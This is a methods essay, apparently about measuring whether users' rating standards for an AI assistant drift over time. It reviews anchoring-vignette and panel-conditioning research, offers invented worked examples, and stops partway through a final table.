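Users who rate three reference answers as a separate block may therefore spread them across the whole scale in every round. Their ratings would hardly change even if they had become much stricter about live answers, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the standard had not changed. Mixing the reference answers in with live ones would reduce this risk, because users would judge both against the same set of answers.

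### Scores that rise without better work

On one online labour market, average feedback scores rose sharply over time without a matching rise in quality. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), whose work Chen and colleagues summarise, call this reputation inflation. As more workers received high scores, employers could learn less about a worker from a high score.

A likely reason for the rise in ratings is that they affect workers' prospects. A worker who gets four stars when everyone else gets five may lose a future job, so employers have a reason to be generous. Each generous rating then raises the average that the next employer feels obliged to match. Getting used to better work can't explain the rise, since it would make employers stricter.

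The pressure to inflate ratings is probably weaker for an assistant, because a thumbs-down doesn't threaten anyone's livelihood. It may be weaker still for a reference answer, which users may know is only a test item. An employer could rate an imaginary worker candidly and a real one generously. If users likewise rated reference answers candidly and live answers generously, response consistency would fail, and the inflation would not show up in the reference ratings. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Garg and Johari suggesting that redefining the levels of a scale can counter such inflation. In a panel, though, new labels would interrupt the series of ratings the developer wants to compare.

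### Can users get used to worse answers?

The theories above also predict falling standards. If an assistant's answers slowly get worse, Helson's adaptation level falls with them, and a reference answer that once seemed mediocre begins to look good. If small errors become common, users may count only the larger ones as errors, just as participants called fewer in-between dots blue when blue dots became common.

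Users may also check less when an assistant's answers are usually fluent and usable, because they have little reason to look for mistakes. A flawed reference answer would then get higher ratings because users no longer notice its flaws, although they might penalise those flaws as heavily as before if someone pointed them out. To distinguish this fall in scrutiny from a lower threshold, the developer would need the paired versions described earlier, with and without an error.

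Getting used to agreeable answers may raise people's standard for friendliness. A user who is constantly praised may come to see flattery as normal and mark down a plain, accurate answer because it seems cold. Their standard for accuracy could rise, fall or stay the same.

In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm versions of a model lost much of their early lead over cold ones in how engaging people found them. Adaptation-level theory would predict this if each group got used to its own version. The theory also implies that, if both groups had rated the same neutral answer every week, the warm group's ratings of it would have fallen and the cold group's would have risen. But participants rated only their own new conversations. They may instead have grown bored with the warm style without changing how they would rate anything else.

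In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025), participants judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. After repeatedly seeing the responses of an AI system that leaned towards "sad", they answered "sad" more often themselves. This shows that AI output can alter later judgements, but it has little direct bearing on rating standards, because participants learned a bias in classifying faces and the experiment did not measure how good an AI answer had to be before they accepted it.

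Chen and colleagues propose a more direct experiment, which they have not run. Researchers would give people either a stronger or a weaker assistant for matched tasks, then show everyone the same saved pairs of answers. Participants would choose the better answer in each pair and judge whether each answer was acceptable.

If standards follow experience, people who had used the stronger assistant should accept fewer of the saved answers, but both groups should mostly agree on which answers are better. Ratings from before the trial would show whether the weaker assistant had made people more lenient or the stronger one had made them stricter. The proposal includes a delayed follow-up to measure how long any difference lasts. A difference that disappeared within a day would matter little for a panel that meets every few months, unless users had been working with the assistant just before each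 round.

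## How well have anchoring vignettes held up when tested?

Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* that many anchoring vignettes already in use had never been formally tested for response consistency or vignette equivalence. Reference answers depend on the same two assumptions, so the existing tests are the best available guide to how reference answers might fail. Most of these tests concern health, where researchers can compare ratings with measurements.

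### Rating a description of yourself

One way to test response consistency is to have people rate a vignette that describes them, without telling them that it does. Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues did this in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency* (2011) with members of an American internet panel of about 2,500 adults. Voňková, who helped run the study, describes it more fully in *The Use of Subjective Survey Data* (2011).

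In December 2008, respondents rated their difficulties in several areas of health, from "none" to "extreme". They also answered specific questions about each area, which for sleep covered how long they took to fall asleep, how often they woke in the night and how rested they felt in the morning. In March 2009, the researchers turned each person's answers into a "replica" vignette. Someone who had reported needing half an hour to fall asleep read that "John" usually needed half an hour or more. To make the replica harder to recognise, the researchers showed it in random order with two other vignettes, which always described a different state of health.

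If people judge John by the standard they use for themselves, the ratings of the replicas should have the same distribution as the earlier self-ratings. The last column below shows the spread in people's perceptions of the replicas that would explain the variation in the ratings if the thresholds were the same, with the spread for self-ratings set at 1.

| Area of health | Same distribution? | Same distribution if the replica came first? | Spread for replicas |
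|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Yes, within chance | Yes, within chance | 1.00 |
| Mobility | No | Yes, within chance | 1.19 |
| Concentration and memory | No | No | 1.26 |
| Breathing | No | No | 1.18 |
| Mood | No | No | 1.01 |

For concentration and breathing, people rated the replica's problems as clearly more serious than their own. They may have judged themselves more leniently than they judged others, which would violate response consistency. But the replicas may also have been inaccurate, since six questions about forgotten names, news items and keys may not capture what people mean by trouble concentrating. Mistakes in answering the specific questions would also have made the replicas look worse on average, because most respondents were healthy and an error could hardly make them look healthier.

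Noise can have a similar effect. Suppose that 5% of people rate their own problems as severe or worse. If their perceptions of the replicas are 26% more spread out, as in the row for concentration, almost 10% will rate the replicas as severe or worse, even though their thresholds are the same. Voňková found that such noise typically accounts for only part of the shift in the ratings, and it can't explain the result for mood, where the spread was almost unchanged. After a more detailed statistical analysis, Kapteyn and colleagues suspected the quality of the replicas more than response consistency.

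The mobility result suggests that the other vignettes influenced the ratings, as other voices did in the speech tests. However, only about a third of respondents saw the replica first, so a real difference would also have been harder to detect in that group.

The encouraging case is sleep, where the replica ratings matched the December self-ratings more closely than people's own March self-ratings did. Three specific questions seem to describe sleep well, and people rated a good description much as they had rated themselves.

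### Checking vignettes against measurements

Researchers can also estimate people's thresholds from an objective measure and compare them with the thresholds implied by their vignette ratings. Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues (2011), in *Validating the use of anchoring vignettes*, asked students in Ireland how much they drank and how much of a problem they considered their drinking. The students also rated vignettes about drinking. The researchers compared several statistical models using the Akaike information criterion, which measures how closely a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. In the best-scoring model, students had different standards, but each student applied the same standard to the vignettes and to themselves.

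This supports response consistency only if the amount students drink is a good measure of what they are judging. If the same amount harms some groups more than others, the model will register a real difference in harm as a difference in standards. Also, the model that scores best among the candidates can still be wrong.

*Slipping Anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2011) used a wider range of measurements from a survey of older people in England. These included tests of memory and planning for cognition, and walking speed, strength and the ability to carry out daily activities for mobility.

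Suppose employed and unemployed people do equally well on all the mobility measures, but the unemployed report more difficulty getting around. If the measures capture every real difference in mobility between the groups, the unemployed must be quicker to call a given difficulty a problem, and their vignette ratings should show the same tendency. Bago d'Uva and colleagues found that the thresholds inferred from self-ratings and the measures did not match those inferred from vignettes for either cognition or mobility, so response consistency failed in both areas.

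Anchoring vignettes might fail if people judge themselves and imaginary people by different standards. For example, people who are out of work may feel pressure, or have a financial incentive, to describe their own health as poor, but they gain nothing by exaggerating an imaginary person's problems. Users of an assistant could also have motives, such as punishing a company that has just raised its prices, that they might act on only when rating live answers.

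The test can also fail because of a real but unmeasured difference between groups. If the unemployed suffer more pain, they may report more difficulty even though they walk just as fast. Bago d'Uva and colleagues therefore ran a weaker test that compares only the distances between neighbouring thresholds. Unmeasured pain would shift all the estimated thresholds by the same amount, leaving these distances unchanged. With this test, they no longer rejected response consistency for cognition, but they still rejected it for mobility.

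Passing the weaker test is less reassuring, however. If users rated every saved answer half a star lower than an equally good live one, they would violate response consistency but still pass, because the distances between their thresholds would be the same for both kinds of answer.

The researchers also tested vignette equivalence, using pairs of vignettes. In one pair, Tom has swollen legs and finds it an effort to walk around his home, while Robert can walk 200 metres without difficulty but tires after a kilometre. If everyone perceives both men in the same way, the perceived gap between their mobility should be the same in every group. The gaps between vignettes differed between groups for both cognition and mobility, so vignette equivalence failed.

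This check would miss a group that sees both men as healthier by the same amount, and the Chinese ratings of Moses and the other characters are open to the same doubt. A developer could still use the check over time. If the perceived distance between two reference answers changes between rounds, users have come to see at least one of them differently.

How much a correction helps can depend heavily on the choice of vignette. Voňková compared older Europeans' ratings of their own cognition with their results on several tests. She predicted both from characteristics such as age, education and country, then measured how closely the two sets of predictions agreed. For number skills, the correlation was 0.75 without a vignette correction and 0.54, 0.72 or 0.78 with one, depending on which of three vignettes she used.

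In the survey's second wave, a correction raised the correlation for mobility from 0.55 to 0.63 but lowered it for number skills from 0.71 to 0.40. A higher correlation doesn't prove that response consistency holds. But the results suggest that correcting with one badly chosen reference answer could give a developer a worse estimate than the uncorrected ratings.

### What better wording can repair

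Anchoring vignettes sometimes fail because respondents imagine the wrong person. Surveys usually ask respondents to imagine the characters as being of their own age and background. *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies* (Grol-Prokopczyk, 2014) describes research in which older people seem to have overlooked this instruction. They rated the characters' health more harshly than younger respondents did, apparently because they pictured someone younger than themselves. After the vignette correction, health no longer seemed to decline with age, which is implausible. Datta Gupta and colleagues had found a similar pattern with vignettes about work disability.

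In a survey of 1,765 Americans, Grol-Prokopczyk tested two ways of making the characters' age more prominent. One was a short opening instruction that called the characters "people your age". The other gave each character an age close to the respondent's, as in "John, age 65". Both worked better than the usual instructions. The evidence is indirect, because she had no objective measure of health and judged the wordings by whether the implausible age pattern disappeared.

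She also randomly assigned people to rate characters of their own sex or the opposite sex. Ratings depended more on the respondent's sex than on the character's. Using characters of the opposite sex may therefore be less of a problem than researchers had feared.

When researchers match a character to each respondent, people no longer rate identical vignettes. The researchers must assume that John seems equally healthy at 40 and at 70 if his symptoms are the same. Ratings can't confirm this, because people who rate the older John differently may see his health differently or may judge him by a different standard.

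The same problem would arise if a developer gave programmers a saved exchange about code and lawyers one about contracts. Each group might judge its exchange more the way it judges its own work, but the developer could no longer compare the two groups' standards. Comparisons over time would be less affected, as long as each user saw the same exchange in every round.

Vignette writers also have to compromise on how much detail to include. Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, wrote vignettes for patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis, a chronic skin disease. Precise descriptions help readers picture the same state of health, but each added detail may make the character less like the reader.

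In trial interviews, people who had never had a particular impairment found it harder to imagine themselves in the character's place, and they used the answer categories differently. Better wording can't make up for that lack of experience. Similarly, users who have never asked an assistant for legal advice may have no standard of their own for rating a saved legal answer.

### The same vignettes, months later

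Vignettes can show a change over time only if ratings of an unchanged vignette are also steady enough for a real shift to stand out. Topp and colleagues used their vignettes to look for response shift in 100 patients in Hamburg, half with each disease. They chose patients whose doctors expected their health to change in the following months, since a change in health often changes how people judge it.

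Each patient rated sixteen vignettes, two for each of eight areas such as pain, energy and social life. Three to six months later, 93 of the patients rated the same vignettes again. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a better quality of life. The table shows seven of the vignettes, including those with the largest rises, the largest fall, and the highest and lowest intraclass correlations.

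| Vignette | Average change | Standard deviation of individual changes | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on activities, physical causes, I | +7.8* | 23.8 | 0.22 |
| Pain, II | +6.5* | 23.9 | 0.40 |
| Limits on activities, emotional causes, I | +4.7* | 20.5 | 0.53 |
| Energy, I | 0.0 | 17.3 | 0.55 |
| Mental health, II | −0.8 | 16.5 | 0.31 |
| Social life, I | −1.1 | 22.7 | 0.11 |
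| Physical abilities, I | −2.4 | 25.6 | 0.40 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from lasting differences between patients. It is 1 when patients differ from one another and each repeats their first rating exactly. Here it ranged from 0.11 to 0.55 across the sixteen vignettes. For nine of them it was below 0.40, which Topp and colleagues class as poor. Even the highest value is slightly below the reliability of 0.586 that Zhang and colleagues found for the repeated research idea.

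The average ratings were much steadier. Topp and colleagues conclude that they did not change significantly, but three of the sixteen averages did, all upward. About one would be expected to by chance. The largest rise remains significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Across all sixteen vignettes, ratings rose by 1.9 points on average. Patients may therefore have become slightly more lenient, but the separate tests can't establish this because the same people rated every vignette.

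### Why an average can be useful when individual ratings are not

Topp and colleagues found that the average ratings hardly moved, but the individual changes on a typical vignette had a standard deviation of about 21 points. On one vignette, they ranged from a fall of 70 to a rise of 100. If patients had only become 5 points more lenient, every patient's rating would have risen by 5 points, and so would the average. Most of the movement was therefore not a shift that patients shared.

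Rises and falls largely cancel out in an average. With 93 patients, a standard deviation of 21 gives the average change a standard error of 2.2 points (21 divided by the square root of 93). With 1,000 patients, it would be 0.7. A 20-point change could easily be noise in one patient, but not in the average of 93.

The study was still too small to rule out a modest shared shift. On a typical vignette, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 6 points and would usually have missed one of 3 points. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies and found that the median recalibration was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. With a rough standard deviation of 21 points, that is a shift of about 4 to 6 points. A panel of similar size could therefore easily miss a meaningful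 change in users' standard.

Individual changes can cancel out without being random, since half the patients may have become stricter and the other half more lenient. To check for this, Topp and colleagues had patients explain each rating aloud. Three researchers then compared the explanations twenty patients gave for the general-health vignettes at the two interviews. They could not agree on what would count as a change in reasoning, since a patient might mention different details at the two interviews without judging the vignette differently.

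Comparing each patient's changes across all sixteen vignettes might have worked better. Someone who had become stricter would tend to lower most of their ratings, while random changes would go in both directions. In a panel of assistant users, the same comparison could reveal that programmers had become stricter and other users more lenient, even if the overall average stayed the same.

A low intraclass correlation is not always a bad sign for a fixed item, because it can mean that raters agree with one another. Individual ratings of the second mental-health vignette and the second energy vignette were almost equally unstable, with standard deviations of 16.5 and 16.8 points. Their intraclass correlations were 0.31 and 0.51 because patients disagreed with one another more about the energy vignette. If all users saw a reference answer the same way and applied the same standard, its intraclass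 correlation would be close to zero even with little noise in the ratings.

The standard deviation of the changes is therefore a better guide to how many raters a panel needs. For pain, energy and social life, the score came from one question with five answers spaced 25 points apart. The standard deviations for these vignettes were 17 to 24 points, or roughly 0.7 to 0.95 stars on a five-star scale.

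### Small average changes in arthritis patients

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether vignettes can detect response shift. Topp and colleagues report that Korfage and colleagues (2007) considered them useful for this in a study of patients with prostate cancer. Hinz and colleagues (2016) concluded that vignettes were unsuitable for correcting self-ratings. Both teams used a single rating line instead of a questionnaire with several questions.

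Ward, Hu and colleagues (2018) provide a useful comparison in *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question*, although they were not studying changes in standards. They followed 169 people with active rheumatoid arthritis who were about to start stronger treatment. Before treatment, and again one or four months later, the patients rated mild, moderate and severe cases of the disease and then their own health, on a scale from 0 (worst imaginable health) to 1 (perfect health).

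| | Before | After | Average change | Standard deviation of individual changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild case | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.02 | 0.19 |
| Moderate case | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.03 | 0.24 |
| Severe case | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 | 0.20 |
| Own health | 0.55 | 0.68 | +0.13 | 0.22 |

The changes for the severe case and the patients' own health were statistically significant, while those for the mild and moderate cases were not. The patients' average rating of their own health rose from 18% to 65% of the way between the moderate and mild cases, so a small change in standards can't explain most of the improvement. Joint examinations and blood tests also showed that their arthritis had become less active, so the vignettes led to a sensible conclusion at group level.

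The vignettes were less useful for individuals. Ward and colleagues assigned each patient to the case closest to their self-rating at each visit, then asked whether their arthritis had improved since the start of the study. Of the 101 who said it had, 40 had moved to a milder case, 50 had stayed in the same one and 11 had moved to a more severe one. Some of the 50 were already closest to the mild case and couldn't move to a better one, but that can't explain the 11 who moved to a more severe case.

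The ratings may also look steadier than they would in an ordinary panel, because Ward and colleagues had excluded 26 people who rated the mild case as less healthy than the severe one. As in Hamburg, the average changes were small and tended towards leniency. Patients may have shifted their standards slightly, or responded differently because they had rated the same descriptions before.

### Would users judge a stranger's exchange as they judge their own?

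Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, propose a definition of response shift that covers people's judgements of themselves, of other people and of objects, such as works of art. Ratings of an assistant's answers would fit this definition. Sprangers and colleagues also warn that no quantitative method can establish on its own that a rating changed because its meaning changed.

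For reference answers, the main doubt about response consistency is whether users judge a stranger's saved exchange as they judge an answer to their own request. A user with her own task knows what she wants, can often check whether the answer works, and has to deal with the consequences if it doesn't. She might judge a stranger's exchange more leniently because its mistakes don't affect her, or more harshly because the answer hasn't saved her any time. We can't tell from the health studies which is more likely.

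A difference between the two standards would distort the correction only if it changed between rounds, so the developer needs to measure it more than once.

One way to do this would be to adapt the replica vignettes and show users their own earlier exchanges as if they were someone else's. No published study appears to have tried this with an assistant. The test could run as follows:

1. Users rate live answers as usual. With their permission, the developer saves a random selection of the exchanges they rated.
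2. A few weeks later, the developer removes names and other identifying details and shows each exchange to the same user again, mixed in with other people's.
3. The form tells a random half of the users that the exchange is their own. The other half see it under the same heading as the strangers' exchanges.
4. After giving their ratings, users say whether they recognised any of the exchanges.

Telling users that their own exchange belongs to someone else would be a lie. A neutral heading such as "saved exchange" would avoid the lie, and the developer could explain the purpose afterwards.

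The comparison is between the half of the exchanges labelled as the user's own and the other half. Comparing the new ratings with the original live ones would be misleading, because users may have changed their standard or forgotten details since then. Ratings also vary by chance, so answers that first received five stars will tend to score lower the second time. Because the labels are random, these effects should be the same in both halves.

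Suppose the developer runs the test twice, with exchanges from January and then from July. The invented figures below are average stars.

| | January exchanges | July exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the user's own | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Not labelled as the user's own | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In January, users rated an exchange 0.4 stars lower when they weren't told it was theirs. By July, the difference had shrunk to 0.1. If users treated the reference answers the same way, ratings of those answers would have risen by 0.3 stars relative to the standard users apply to their own exchanges. Subtracting that rise from the change in live ratings would make the live answers appear 0.3 stars worse than they were. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star and there are 400 in each of the four groups, the change in the difference has a standard error of 0.1 stars, so chance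 alone would be unlikely to produce a shift of 0.3.

This test would avoid the biggest weakness of the health replicas, because users would see the actual exchange rather than a researcher's summary of their situation. Recognition would be a greater problem, though, since users may remember an unusual request or their own phrasing. Those who recognise an unlabelled exchange may judge it as their own, which would make the difference look smaller than it is. The developer can't just exclude these users, because people are probably more likely to remember especially good or bad answers. Rewriting the request would make it harder to recognise, but users would then be judging a slightly different exchange.

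By the time users see their exchange again, they have usually finished the task, and a bad answer can no longer harm them. The test therefore measures whether people judge an exchange differently when they know it is theirs, but not how they judge an answer they still need.

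## What does repeated rating do to the ratings?

People who rate the same answers in every round may come to rate them differently from people who see them once. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning, a change in people's survey responses caused by taking part in earlier rounds. In a panel with reference answers, it could come from practice, recognition or familiarity.

With practice, users learn how the scale works and which flaws to expect. Someone who has found an invented quotation in a reference answer may look for one next time and give a lower rating, even though she is no stricter in her daily work. Recognition can hide a real change, because a user who remembers giving an answer three stars may give it three stars again. Familiarity tends to raise ratings, because a text is easier to read the second time and people may mistake that ease for quality.

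Suppose users have become 0.3 stars stricter in everyday use since January while live answers have stayed the same, so live ratings have fallen by 0.3 stars. The invented figures below show what a developer would conclude after subtracting the change in the reference ratings.

| Effect of repetition | Change in reference rating | Apparent change in live quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | 0.0 |
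| Practice: users find more flaws in the references and take off another 0.2 stars | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Recognition: half the users repeat their January rating | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Familiarity: the references seem 0.2 stars better | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Recognition also makes the panel look more precise than it is. Rettig and Blom point out in *Memory Effects as a Source of Bias in Repeated Survey Measurement* that repeated surveys generally rely on the assumption that people answer each time without using their earlier answers. If users copy their old ratings, their individual changes shrink, which reduces both the average change and its standard error, so the developer becomes more confident in the estimate even though it is less accurate.

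The row on practice is based on the assumption that users become stricter only towards the reference answers. But a user who has caught an invented quotation in a reference answer may also start checking quotations in her own work. Her live and reference ratings then fall together, so the subtraction works for her, but she is no longer typical of users outside the panel. Before applying the panel's correction to everyone's live ratings, a developer should check that members' and non-members' live ratings still move together.

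### Bank customers who had seen the vignettes before

The closest existing study, *Question Order and Panel Conditioning Analysing Self-Reported Data* (Paccagnella and Guidolin, 2023), examined satisfaction with online banking in Italy using a web survey that ran in May and September 2015. Of the 1,051 people who answered in September, 538 had answered in May and 513 were new.

Respondents rated how satisfied they were with the ease of navigating their bank's website. They also rated the satisfaction of two imaginary customers, Carl and Marine. Carl checks his latest transactions in under a minute, while Marine can't find the menu for last month's expenses and has to phone the call centre. The table shows the September ratings.

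| Rating | Carl, new raters | Carl, returning raters | Marine, new raters | Marine, returning raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied | 45% | 40% | 9% | 7% |
| Satisfied | 46% | 51% | 31% | 26% |
| Neither | 7% | 7% | 23% | 19% |
| Dissatisfied | 1% | 2% | 28% | 35% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0% | 0% | 9% | 12% |

On a scale from one ("very dissatisfied") to five ("very satisfied"), Marine's average is about 3.0 among new raters and 2.8 among returning raters. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Carl's averages are closer, at 4.4 and 4.3. Practice would produce this pattern if people paid more attention to Marine's trouble on a second reading.

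Paccagnella and Guidolin analysed only the September answers. The returning raters may have judged Marine just as harshly in May, in which case repetition would not explain their harshness. The survey was designed to re-interview only about half of May's respondents, so those who were not re-interviewed had not all refused. But interviewing stopped once the target was reached, which may have favoured people who respond quickly.

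The threshold model, which attributes differences in Marine's ratings to differences in rating standards, gives weaker evidence of conditioning. Paccagnella and Guidolin compared returning and new raters on their own satisfaction and on four threshold parameters, separately for each of two question orders. One of the ten comparisons was significant at the 5% level. Ten independent tests would produce at least one such result about 40% of the time if there were no real differences.

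A random half of the respondents rated Carl and Marine before themselves, and the others rated themselves first. Among new raters, those who saw the vignettes first were 0.38 units more satisfied with their own bank (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69), in the same units as the comparison of China and Mexico. Reading about Marine's trouble may have made their own experience seem better. Among returning raters, the difference was 0.22 units and not statistically significant.

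For one type of customer, a man under 50 from southern Italy with little education and no job, who lives with others and has had no trouble with his account, the model predicts these chances of answering "very satisfied":

| | Rates himself first | Rates the vignettes first |
|---|---|---|
| New rater | 31% | 41% |
| Returning rater | 27% | 32% |

Paccagnella and Guidolin conclude that order matters less once people know the vignettes. The figures fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the two order effects differ by about 0.15 units and the standard error of that difference is 0.22, by a rough calculation from the published tests.

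Paccagnella followed the returning respondents from May to September in an analysis published in 2021. According to the later paper, putting the vignettes first raised their satisfaction ratings in May but had almost no effect in September. The same people took part both times, so a change in who answered can't explain the result. The data still come from the same survey, so this isn't independent confirmation.

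If the effect is real, reference answers could alter live ratings in a panel's first round but not in later ones, and the difference would look like a change in the assistant. The developer could reduce this risk by running a trial round first and leaving it out of the comparison.

### How long do people remember a rating?

A user may repeat a rating because she remembers it, because she still holds the same view, or by chance. Only memory hides a real change in her standard. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, tried to separate memory from the other two causes.

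In November 2018, members of the German Internet Panel, a survey of the general population, answered two questions about the environment on a scale from 0 to 10. Four months later, 3,809 of them said whether they remembered each answer. Those who said yes repeated the answer, and the others gave their best guess.

| | Share of cases | Matched the original answer exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to remember | 31% | 34% |
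| Did not claim to remember | 69% | 27% |

If stable opinions and luck produce the same share of matches in both rows, memory accounts for the extra 7 percentage points in the first row, which is about 2% of all cases. If 2% of a panel repeated old ratings from memory, a 0.50-star shift would appear as 0.49 stars.

This estimate could be too high, because people with firm opinions may be more likely both to say they remember their earlier answer and to match it. The gap shrank to 2.5 percentage points in a statistical model that also allowed for extreme answers, how certain people felt and other differences. The estimate could also be too low, because someone who vaguely remembers a high rating may give another high one without matching it exactly. The participants were also trying to reproduce an old answer, so the study measures how many could do so, not how many would if asked for a fresh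 judgement.

Earlier studies cited by Rettig and Struminskaya found that respondents repeated their answers more often after shorter intervals. About 70% of respondents matched their first answer after nine minutes, 61% after twenty minutes and 40% after two weeks, compared with 29% after four months. The questions and scales differed, so these figures give only a rough idea of how fast people forget. They suggest that two weeks may be too short a gap and that four months removes most of the problem, at least for survey questions. Within the four-month study, waiting 150 days instead of 91 made no detectable difference, although the researchers did not assign the intervals at random.

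People remember some ratings better than others. Respondents were 16 percentage points more likely to claim they remembered an answer if it was at either end of the scale. Users may likewise remember giving a reference answer one star or five but forget giving it three. Ratings of the low and high references would then stay the same while ratings of the middle one changed. A developer might mistake this for a change in how users space out their ratings.

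Reference answers may be easier to remember than survey questions, because an unusual request or a long reply gives raters more to recognise. Rettig and Struminskaya warn that people may better remember questions they have answered many times, whereas the questions in their study had appeared only once before.

For AI output, the evidence on memory is indirect. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* rated the similarity of some pairs of answers a second time, after what the paper calls a substantial delay and with the order of the answers reversed. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on the five-point scale, depending on the question. Either stable judgement or memory could explain such small changes. Reversing the order stops annotators from copying a remembered position, but they could still repeat a remembered score because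 two texts are equally similar in either order.

People seem to reproduce details less reliably. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators marked errors in machine translations and repeated the task two months later. The same annotator's markings overlapped in only about 30% of cases, so it is unlikely that people were copying their earlier work from memory. A user who noticed a flaw in January may also miss it in July without having become less careful over time.

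Asking users to ignore their old ratings would probably do little. Rettig and Struminskaya describe a study in which some people were encouraged to repeat their earlier answers and others were discouraged from doing so. This made almost no difference to how consistent the answers were after 17 to 25 days.

### Does a text seem better the second time?

In the illusory truth effect, people tend to rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, even when the statements are false. The usual explanation is that people read a repeated statement more easily and treat that ease as a sign of truth. A related effect, mere exposure, raises ratings of other qualities, such as how much people like something or how important it seems. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) notes that most studies of illusory truth don't test whether the effect is specific to truth. Either effect could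 raise a panel's ratings of overall quality when it sees the same answers again.

In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) compared truth ratings for repeated and new statements immediately, one day, one week and one month after the first viewing. Across 567 people, the average rating was 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones. The difference shrank as the interval grew but was still present after a month.

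*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) reports two experiments in which people saw trivia statements up to 9 and up to 27 times. The more often people saw a statement, the truer they judged it to be. Members of a monthly panel would see a reference answer nine times within nine months, although with far longer gaps than in a typical experiment. If repetition had the same effect on reference answers, their ratings could rise from round to round, just as they would if users were becoming more lenient.

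There is good reason to doubt that repetition would raise ratings in a rating panel. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) cites earlier work in which repetition did not raise truth ratings if people had also rated the statement's truth the first time they saw it. Panel members rate every reference answer from the start, so repetition might never raise their ratings. But that finding concerns the truth of short statements and may not hold for the quality of a whole answer, which also depends on tone, layout and usefulness.

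In both patient studies that repeated health vignettes, average ratings rose slightly the second time. The returning bank customers, however, rated Marine lower than new customers did. Familiarity could explain the rises and practice could explain the lower ratings, but differences in people's standards could also explain either result. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need people who rate the same items on the same date without having seen them before.

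### Comparing returning users with newcomers

A developer can recruit new users at each round and have them rate the same reference answers for the first time. Their ratings can't reflect practice in the panel, memory of the items or familiarity with the text. Suppose that a reference answer gets these average ratings:

| | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who joined in January and returned in July | 3.6 | 3.1 | −0.5 |
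| First-time raters, a new group each time | 3.6 | 3.4 | −0.2 |

Besides repetition, the two groups differ in who joined and how long they have used the assistant. The results above therefore don't establish that users in general became stricter by 0.2 stars and that repetition caused the remaining 0.3. Each row below describes a case that would produce exactly these results.

| Main cause of the gap | All users become stricter | Effect of six more months of use | Effect of repetition | July's newcomers more lenient from the start |
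|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Experience with the assistant | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Different people joined | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.3 |

The returning users' change of −0.5 is the sum of the first three columns of figures. The newcomers' change of −0.2 is the sum of the first and last columns. In the third row, early users were enthusiasts, while July's newcomers are less demanding people who have only just tried an assistant. The newcomers' leniency partly hides how much stricter everyone has become.

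Whether the assistant appears to have got better or worse can depend on what caused the gap. Suppose the returning users' live ratings fell by 0.4 stars and repetition affected only the ratings of reference answers. If repetition caused the gap, a stricter standard lowered the live ratings by 0.2 stars, and worse answers account for the other 0.2. If experience or a different intake caused it, the stricter standard lowered the live ratings by 0.5 stars, so better answers must have raised them by 0.1.

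The banking survey allows a rough comparison of this kind for people's ratings of their own bank. Paccagnella, Guidolin and Basei (2018), in *Priming effects and customer satisfaction towards online banking services*, report that the share of "very satisfied" customers fell from 37.5% in May to 35.1% in September. They suggest that satisfaction may really have fallen, or that returning respondents may have answered more thoughtfully because they already knew the questionnaire.

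Everyone in May was a first-time rater. In September, about 38% of new raters were "very satisfied", almost the same as in May, but only about 33% of returning raters were. Paccagnella and Guidolin also used a threshold model and found no clear change in first-time raters' satisfaction or standards between the two months. A bank that followed only returning customers might therefore have worried about a decline that new respondents did not show. However, the difference between the September groups is only borderline statistically significant, and differences in who was in each group could explain some of it.

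Randomly delaying when some users start rating would separate the effect of repeated rating from the effects of experience with the assistant and of when users were recruited. The developer could recruit 800 users in January, have a random half start rating the reference answers immediately, and ask the others to wait until July. By July, both halves would have used the assistant for the same length of time. If the early starters then give a reference answer 3.1 stars and the late starters give it 3.4, repetition is the likely cause. With 400 ratings in each half and a standard deviation of one star, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07 stars.

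Some people will drop out before July, and the two halves may lose different kinds of people. Early starters who found the task tedious may leave, while equally impatient late starters haven't tried it yet. The developer can check for this by comparing the January ratings of early starters who left with those of early starters who stayed. A clear difference would suggest that the July comparison is no longer fair.

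Arena provides a reminder not to attribute every change in experienced raters to practice, since its new voters became harsher too.

### Showing users a different text

The newcomer comparison shows the combined effect of repetition. To find out how much of that effect comes from seeing the same text again, a developer could prepare two matched sets of reference answers and show each user a different set in each round. Users would still gain practice with the scale and with common types of flaw, but they wouldn't recognise the texts or find them familiar.

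Sets A and B will rarely be equally good. If everyone rated A in January and B in July, a difference in quality between the sets would look like a change in the users' standard. Half the panel should therefore rate B in January and A in July. In this invented example, set B is better by 0.3 stars and users have become stricter by 0.2 stars.

| | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
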